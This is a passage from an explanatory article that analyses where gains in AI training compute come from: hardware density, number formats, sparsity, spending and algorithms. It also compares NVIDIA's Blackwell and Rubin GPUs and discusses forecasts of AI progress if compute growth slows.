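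NVIDIA then adapted its chips to the new work, adding matrix instructions in 2017 and, with the H100, the Transformer Engine, which manages 8-bit arithmetic. A researcher who now proposes a very different kind of network has to compete with transformers on hardware that has increasingly favoured them for years. NVIDIA tries to limit this effect. Dally says in NUS Computing's *NUS hosts NVIDIA Chief Scientist William Dally for Distinguished Speakers Series* (2026) that instructions should be "general enough to support almost any application".

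An experiment could measure how well old and new networks each run on old and new chips, but it couldn't include the chips that NVIDIA would have designed if LSTMs had remained dominant. Shapley's averaging can divide the credit for a tested combination, but it can't estimate how well networks would have run on those other chips.

### Finding algorithms takes computing too

Researchers test new methods by training models with them, so algorithmic progress itself uses computing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing in 2024 for the final training runs of its models, and the rest for experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. The paper cites similar proportions for Chinese companies and for the open model family OLMo 3. The growth rates above cover only the computing that goes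 into individual models, so they leave out most of a company's research computing.

The paper models research effort as a mixture of human work, computing for experiments and computing for AI systems that help with research, and weights each input's growth by its share of spending. In a rough calibration, both research effort and algorithmic efficiency grow threefold a year. If computing for experiments made up half of the spending and grew at the same rate as the other inputs, half of the algorithmic gain on a log scale would come from computing, and algorithms' share in the middle estimate would fall from 41% to about 20%. The actual share of spending that goes to computing for experiments is unknown because AI companies don't publish it.

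In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much computing was used to develop 36 innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among innovations that took significant resources, the requirement doubled every year. This supports the view that better algorithms increasingly depend on more computing, although Barnett also found evidence against it.

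### Why a residual can mislead

Economists have a similar problem because they can't observe technological progress directly. In the 1950s Robert Solow measured it as the growth in output that remains after subtracting the contributions of labour and capital. If output grows 3% and more workers and machines contribute 2 percentage points, the remaining point is the Solow residual. Economists usually treat it as the effect of better technology, but it also includes measurement errors and anything else missing from the calculation.

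According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress by assuming that ability (C) equals algorithm quality (A) times training compute (T), then calculating A as C / T. This works only if an algorithm gives the same gain at every scale. The paper contrasts this assumption with an extreme case, C = min(A, T) × T, in which raising A above T adds nothing.

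Suppose this second formula is true, and a developer has an algorithm of quality 1,000 that never improves:

| Year | Computing (T) | Ability (C) | Residual (C / T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 3 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 10,000,000 | 1,000 |

Nobody invented anything in any of these years, but someone who calculates the residual would conclude that algorithms improved tenfold a year until year 4 and then stopped.

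The residual can also mislead when there is a real invention. Compare an old algorithm of quality 1 with the new one of quality 1,000:

| | Computing of 1 | Computing of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Old algorithm | 1 | 1,000 |
| New algorithm | 1 | 1,000,000 |

Ability rises a million-fold when both computing and the algorithm change. Dividing out the thousandfold rise in computing leaves a thousandfold residual, so algorithms get 50% of the credit on a log scale, which is the same split as when computing changes first. If the algorithm changes first, it adds nothing, and computing gets all the credit. Shapley's method averages the two orders and gives algorithms 25%. Real algorithms depend less sharply on scale than the one in this formula, but Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that the residual still gives algorithms too much credit.

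### The case for independent algorithmic progress

Other evidence suggests that algorithms would have improved a good deal without so much extra computing. Barnett asked which of the 36 innovations researchers could have developed under strict limits. One limit was the total computing used to train GPT-2, and another was the speed of eight H100s. Half would still have been possible, and Barnett concludes that such limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

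But half of the innovations may not account for half of the gain. In Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation, two changes produced 88% of the gain on a log scale, so the effect of a limit depends heavily on whether it would have blocked one of the few important ideas. The count also provides little evidence about whether researchers would have recognised the value of an idea that only helps at a scale they couldn't reach.

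Improvements on small, fixed problems are more direct evidence. Ho and colleagues describe an experiment in which Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits. Modern training techniques cut its error rate by 60% without enlarging it. In Karpathy's later work on GPT-2, algorithms and training text contributed far more than hardware to the falling cost of matching that model. According to a study cited by Ho and colleagues, successive versions of one linear optimisation program became more than 1,000 times faster between 1988 and 1995.

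Anson Ho notes in a February 2026 article that language models had improved over the previous year though the computing used to train them had not grown much. He considers better data a more likely explanation than algorithms whose benefits depend on scale. The improvement is good evidence that progress doesn't stop as soon as training runs stop growing. It is weaker evidence that algorithmic progress doesn't depend on computing at all, because companies were still expanding their total computing, including what they used for experiments.

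As budgets grew, researchers also had little reason to look for methods that suit small budgets. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls this directed technical change. Some of the measured scale dependence may therefore reflect what researchers chose to work on.

On balance, the evidence suggests that algorithms and training text contribute substantially, independent of computing power, for small models and fixed targets. For the largest models, nobody has tested how much of the gain would remain with much less computing power, but extrapolations suggest a large part would disappear.

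### What a division can still establish

Dividing a known total gain among its sources can describe how the gain came about, provided the division states the order of the changes or averages over the possible orders. On that basis, it is reasonably safe to say that developers of leading models owe more of their growth in effective computing to higher spending than to cheaper hardware. This holds under all three estimates of algorithmic progress, because hardware prices and training computing are easier to measure than algorithms. It is still unclear whether algorithms contributed more than spending, because the answer differs between the middle and high estimates.

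The shares can't be used to predict what would happen if one source stopped. Some of the algorithmic gain depends on larger training runs and on experiments, so a 41% share for algorithms doesn't mean that 41% of progress would continue if computing stayed fixed.

In Fogelson and colleagues' formula, a developer whose budget never grows gets the gains from hardware and algorithms but not those from rising investment. With the low and middle estimates, that developer's effective computing would grow 2.7- to 3.5-fold a year. But the formula assumes that algorithms help small and large budgets equally, which four of the same researchers question in their work with Gundlach. If algorithms bring only a 1.3- to 1.6-fold gain a year on a fixed budget, the total is 1.7- to 2.1-fold, compared with 9- to 11-fold for developers whose spending keeps up with the leaders.

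## Which of these sources can keep delivering?

Dally credits most of the gain in advertised GPU speed since 2012 to smaller number formats and matrix instructions, and both now have little room left for improvement. Chips could still become far more energy-efficient before they reach physical limits, but efficiency has improved more slowly than advertised speed. The table gives a rough upper limit for each source. These limits overlap, so they can't be multiplied together.

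| Source | Further gain | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction overhead | 1.1 | Removing all of it |
| Number formats | 2 | Models that work as well with 2 bits as with 4 |
| Structured sparsity | 2 | Keeping one value in four instead of two |
| Software tuning of large training runs | about 3 | Using the chip's whole peak instead of a third of it |
| Transistor density | about 1.6 by 2037 | Following the industry roadmap, without stacking circuits |
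| Energy per operation | about 200 | Reaching the estimated physical limit |

### Instructions, number formats and sparsity

GPUs now spend about 11% of their energy preparing instructions. Removing all this overhead would allow about 12% more arithmetic for the same energy (1 / (1 − 0.11) ≈ 1.12).

Going from 4 bits to 2 would probably double the peak speed again, but it might degrade models too much. In Kumar and colleagues' formula, with the same illustrative γ of 3, a model keeps 40% of its effective size at 4 bits and 12% at 2 bits. A 2-bit model would have to be about 3.5 times as large as a 4-bit one to match it, and the extra computation would outweigh the doubled speed. Better training methods may reduce this penalty, as they did for 4 bits.

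Dally is more optimistic. In *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, he says formats can go "quite a bit less than four bits", and points out that arithmetic coding, a compression method, can store a value in less than one bit on average. Compression saves memory and bandwidth, but the chip normally has to unpack the values before it multiplies them, so the arithmetic may not get faster.

Dally also suggests storing numbers as logarithms. Multiplication then becomes easy, because 2³ × 2^1.5 only requires adding 3 and 1.5. Adding two such numbers is hard, but a chip can avoid most of the work. If the exponents come in steps of one eighth, the chip keeps eight running totals, one for each possible fractional part of the exponent. After summing perhaps 100,000 products, it multiplies each total by a constant and adds the eight results. In Dally's example, the largest rounding error is 9%, compared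 with 13% for an ordinary floating-point format. One extra mantissa bit would reduce the error more, by roughly half.

Rubin extends sparsity to attention. NVIDIA describes a method in which the chip calculates all the attention scores, keeps two of every four, and skips the rest in later steps. This doesn't require pruning the model's parameters, but it speeds up only part of the attention calculation.

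### Moving data and joining dies

Reading a 32-bit number from a small memory next to the arithmetic unit takes about 5 picojoules in Dally's figures. Reading it from a memory spread over the whole chip takes 50, of which 45 go to moving the address and the data. Reading it from off-chip memory takes roughly ten times as much as that. A program that keeps its numbers near the arithmetic units can therefore save most of this energy. However, arithmetic used the bulk of the energy in a research chip that Dally describes. If arithmetic's share is more than half, eliminating all other energy use would improve efficiency by less than a factor of 2.

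Another NVIDIA research chip achieved 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per second per watt, according to Dally. This is about 4.5 times the B200's advertised efficiency with sparsity. But the chip did so at its lowest voltage and presumably its lowest clock speed, which is less than a tenth of its highest. A GPU slowed by that much would need over ten times as many circuits to perform the same number of operations per second.

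Memory bandwidth has recently grown faster than its long-run trend. NVIDIA lists 19.2 trillion bytes per second for Rubin, 2.4 times Blackwell's figure, and most of the increase comes from a connection twice as wide. NVIDIA had originally announced 22 trillion, and Windows Report's *NVIDIA Reportedly Reduces Rubin HBM4 Bandwidth Target Amid Supply Constraints* attributes the reduction to limits at the memory suppliers. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Rubin, Rubin Ultra Platforms Facing Design Spec Issues* reports that NVIDIA has cut the planned memory stacks for the next version, Rubin Ultra, from 16 layers to 12 because too many of the taller stacks would be defective.

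NVIDIA could also join more dies in one package. According to Glenn K. Lockwood, NVIDIA originally planned for Rubin Ultra to have four dies and deliver 100 petaflops in 4-bit arithmetic, with release due in the second half of 2027. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* reports, citing unofficial sources, that NVIDIA cancelled a four-die package for technical reasons.

### NVIDIA's own forecast

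In slides from November 2024, Dally forecast a further tenfold gain in efficiency from better sparsity, number formats and data movement, and a 10- to 100-fold gain from more efficient models. The forecast comes from a chip company's chief scientist, and the slides give no derivation and no date by which the gains would arrive. A tenfold gain would require, for instance, a factor of 2 from formats, 2 from sparsity and 2.5 from data movement, which is nearly all those sources seem to offer. In 2026 Dally said the step after 4 bits would be harder than the earlier ones, but that there was "still room for a bunch of doublings".

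Dally gives MN-Minitron 8B as one example of a more efficient model. It scores 69.5 on a test of general knowledge after training on 0.4 trillion tokens, while the Llama 3 model in the same comparison scores 65 after 15 trillion. But NVIDIA made Minitron by removing parts of a larger model and then using distillation, so, as with DistilBERT, the 0.4 trillion tokens don't include those used to train the larger model.

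### How efficient can transistors become?

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how little energy an operation could use on a chip of the present kind. Each operation switches some transistors and charges some wires:

energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

Q is the energy lost each time a transistor switches, and N is the number of transistors switched, which is also the number of wires charged. L is the average length of a wire, C is its capacitance per metre (the charge each metre holds per volt) and V is the voltage. Halving the voltage cuts the energy lost in the wires to a quarter.

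The researchers gave each quantity a range, such as 30 to 3,000 for N and 0.1 to 0.6 volts for V, which is about 0.7 volts today. They drew random values from these ranges many times. The middle estimate was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the H100's efficiency. The uncertainty is roughly a factor of 5 in either direction, so the remaining gain could be anywhere from 40-fold to 1,000-fold. At Rahman's rate of 40% a year, a 200-fold gain would take about 16 years.

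The H100 has no 4-bit circuits, so to compare it with a 4-bit limit, Ho and colleagues assumed that a 4-bit operation needs a sixteenth of the energy of a 16-bit one. Rubin can be compared more directly. It performs 35 petaflops at a reported 2,300 watts, or about 1.5 × 10¹³ operations per joule, which leaves room for a gain of about 310-fold before it reaches the limit. The limit applies only to chips that turn the energy stored in their transistors and wires into heat at every switch. Circuits that recover this energy could exceed it, but they would need a very different design.

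Manufacturers may not get close to these limits soon. The researchers cite a 2022 industry roadmap in which transistor gate spacing shrinks only from 48 to 38 nm by 2037. If both dimensions shrink by the same proportion, about 1.6 times as many transistors would fit in the same area. Stacking circuits could add many more transistors, though heat from the lower layers would be harder to remove.

### Epoch AI's forecast of a ceiling

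Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* forecasts when GPUs of the present kind will stop getting faster. Epoch AI fitted a model to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that two variables explained 95% of the variation in 32-bit speed:

log₁₀(speed) = 10.07 + 0.92 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.40 × log₁₀(process node in nm)

The formula counts only the ordinary 32-bit cores and gives speed in operations per second, excluding tensor cores. For an H100, which has 16,896 of these cores and is made on a 4 nm process, it predicts 52 teraflops. The true figure is 67 teraflops, and the formula is probably too low partly because it leaves out clock speed.

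Epoch AI then extended the trends in both variables until they reached a limit. It assumed that transistors can't shrink below about 0.7 nm, slightly more than the width of a silicon atom, and will probably stop shrinking between that size and 3 nm. After that, designers can add cores only by building each from fewer transistors. No GPU in the data had fewer than 600,000 transistors per core, so Epoch AI put the second limit near the historical range. The median dates for reaching the two limits are 2030 and 2033. Epoch AI projected that GPUs will reach their final speed of 100 to 1,000 teraflops between 2027 and 2035.

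Chips released since then have followed a different path:

| GPU | Year | 32-bit teraflops | Per die |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2022 | 67 | 67 |
| Blackwell | 2024 | 80 | 40 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 130 | 65 |

Rubin is already within the range of predicted final speeds, but only because it uses two dies. Speed per die is no higher than in 2022. Epoch AI expected the speed of top GPUs to double every 2.69 years. At that rate, speeds would have risen from the H100's 67 teraflops to about 188 by 2026.

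This doesn't show that GPUs have hit a physical limit early, because NVIDIA used the new transistors for other things. The H100 has about 4.7 million transistors per core. If Rubin's multiprocessors still contain 128 cores each, Rubin has about 12 million. Epoch AI expected this number to fall eventually, but NVIDIA has been adding tensor cores and memory, which the forecast doesn't count. The forecast is therefore a poor guide to AI speed. It also depends on the sizes in process node names, which have shrunk much faster than the transistors themselves.

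### From Blackwell to Rubin

Rubin is a test of whether the previous decade's pattern continues. The Blackwell speeds in the table come from NVIDIA's GB200 data sheet; where it lists only sparse figures, these are halved. Blackwell's power is the earlier estimate from Dally's slides. Rubin's power comes from the Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*, which relies on an unofficial source.

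| | Blackwell | Rubin | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit petaflops | 10 | 35 | 3.5 |
| 4-bit petaflops with sparsity | 20 | 50 | 2.5 |
| 8-bit petaflops | 5 | 17.5 | 3.5 |
| 16-bit petaflops | 2.5 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Transistors (billions) | 208 | 336 | 1.6 |
| Memory bandwidth (trillion bytes per second) | 8 | 19.2 | 2.4 |
| Power limit (watts) | about 940 | 2,300 | 2.4 |

The fivefold gain in NVIDIA's own comparison sets Rubin's speed with sparsity against Blackwell's without it.

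Both GPUs calculate with 4-bit numbers and have two dies of about 800 mm² each, so smaller formats, sparsity and die area contributed nothing to the 3.5-fold gain. Rubin's 3 nm process provides the extra transistors, which account for 38% of the gain on a log scale, as calculated earlier. The remaining factor of 2.2 comes almost entirely from tensor cores that process twice as much data per clock cycle.

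That doubling doesn't appear in 16-bit arithmetic, where the gain is no larger than the increase in transistors. Switching a program from 16 to 8 bits can double its peak speed on Blackwell and raises it 4.4-fold on Rubin. NVIDIA has therefore continued to get more speed from low precision without introducing a smaller format, but only programs that already use 8 or 4 bits benefit.

The same gain can also be divided into higher power and better efficiency. A 2.4-fold increase in power accounts for about 70% of the 3.5-fold gain on a log scale, compared with 16% of the gain from the K20X to the B200. With the 1,800 watts that NVIDIA originally announced for Rubin, the share would be about 52%. Rubin's efficiency gain is even smaller over the B300, which performs 14 petaflops in 4-bit arithmetic at 1,100 watts, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. Rubin is only 1.2 times as efficient as the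 B300 at 2,300 watts and 1.5 times at 1,800.

Power can't keep growing like this without better cooling. SemiAnalysis' *Another Giant Leap* considered more than 1 watt per square millimetre infeasible for a related chip, Rubin CPX, in its cramped enclosure. The main, liquid-cooled Rubin GPU would reach about 1.4 watts per square millimetre if its two dies used all of its power, but the memory uses some of it. Operators may not run the chips at the power limit anyway. NVIDIA's plan for a 100-megawatt data centre has 40,000 Rubin GPUs, or 2,500 watts per GPU, including its share of everything else in the building.

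The old pattern has held only in part. Density contributed a share similar to the 30% it contributed between the K20X and the H100. But new number formats and sparsity, which together account for half of the gain in Dally's list, contributed nothing this time.

### Which growth rate to extend

A forecaster who extends Dally's 5,000-fold gain assumes growth of 103% a year. For that growth to come from the same sources, the number of bits would have to halve three more times, from 4 bits to half a bit, and sparsity and the second die would have to repeat their contributions.

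| What the trend includes | Gain in 12 years | Growth a year | Gain if extended 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 5,000 | 103% | 1,200 |
| Without smaller formats and sparsity | 310 | 61% | 120 |
| Also without the second die | 156 | 52% | 67 |

Even the last row includes the one-time gain from matrix instructions and a doubling of power per die, so it may still be too high.

Rubin's performance fell well short of two forecasts that extend earlier trends by two years. Growth at the 138% a year of Huang's law would have raised the B200's 20 petaflops to 113, but Rubin reached 50. Growth at Del Sozzo and colleagues' 62% a year would have raised Blackwell's 2.5 petaflops in 16-bit arithmetic to 6.6, but Rubin reached 4. One chip is a small sample, and progress has always come in jumps, but shortfalls are what one would expect if the earlier trends included gains that can't be repeated.

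The right rate depends on the question:

| Quantity to forecast | Growth a year |
|---|---|
| Computing that a fixed budget buys | 30 to 41% |
| Computing per unit of energy | about 40% |
| Speed of writing a single reply | 23 to 30%, the trend in memory bandwidth |
| Peak speed of a program that stays at 16 bits | 26% from Blackwell to Rubin |

The lower rates are safer for planning budgets and energy use, because the historical figures also include some gains from smaller number formats. A mixed-format trend can be used to predict the next chip's advertised speed, but only after checking which format the manufacturer plans to use.

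### AI progress with slower growth in computing

Slower growth in computing power could delay AI progress by years. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates the delay using time horizons measured by the research organisation METR. A model's time horizon is how long a person takes to do the software tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

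Whitfill and colleagues assume that the time horizon depends on training computing multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. They also assume that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and that good ideas get harder to find. If computing for experiments grows at a steady rate, algorithms then settle into a steady rate too:

growth of algorithms = (λ / β) × growth of computing for experiments

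λ measures how much extra computing speeds up discovery, and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. Both sources of progress are therefore proportional to growth in computing. If that growth fell by half on a log scale, for example from 4-fold to 2-fold a year, the time horizon would double every 14 months instead of every seven. Going from one-hour tasks to tasks of a working month, about 160 hours, would take 8.5 years instead of 4.3.

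One check compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose methods stay nearly the same from one size to the next. A single slope on a log scale explained 91% of the variation in time horizon, though the largest models fell somewhat below the line. Two families are limited evidence, and the result supports only the link between training computing and time horizon. It doesn't test whether algorithms depend on experiments in the way the model assumes.

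The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections from 2025, in which growth in computing slows from about 2028. AI then completes month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the period of slow growth.

The forecast assumes that computing per dollar of hardware will keep growing at its 2018 to 2025 rate. In the previous section's breakdown, cheaper hardware accounted for 18% of the growth in training computing. If hardware stopped improving and spending grew as before, the doubling time in the model would rise from seven months to about 8.6 months. A slowdown in spending would therefore reduce growth in training computing much more than a slowdown in hardware improvement.

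The forecast could be too pessimistic if algorithms depend less on computing than the model assumes. Whitfill and colleagues also consider a version in which human researchers contribute to algorithmic progress, so a slowdown in computing has less effect as long as the research workforce keeps growing. The main version explicitly rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems take over the research and improve algorithms ever faster without more chips.
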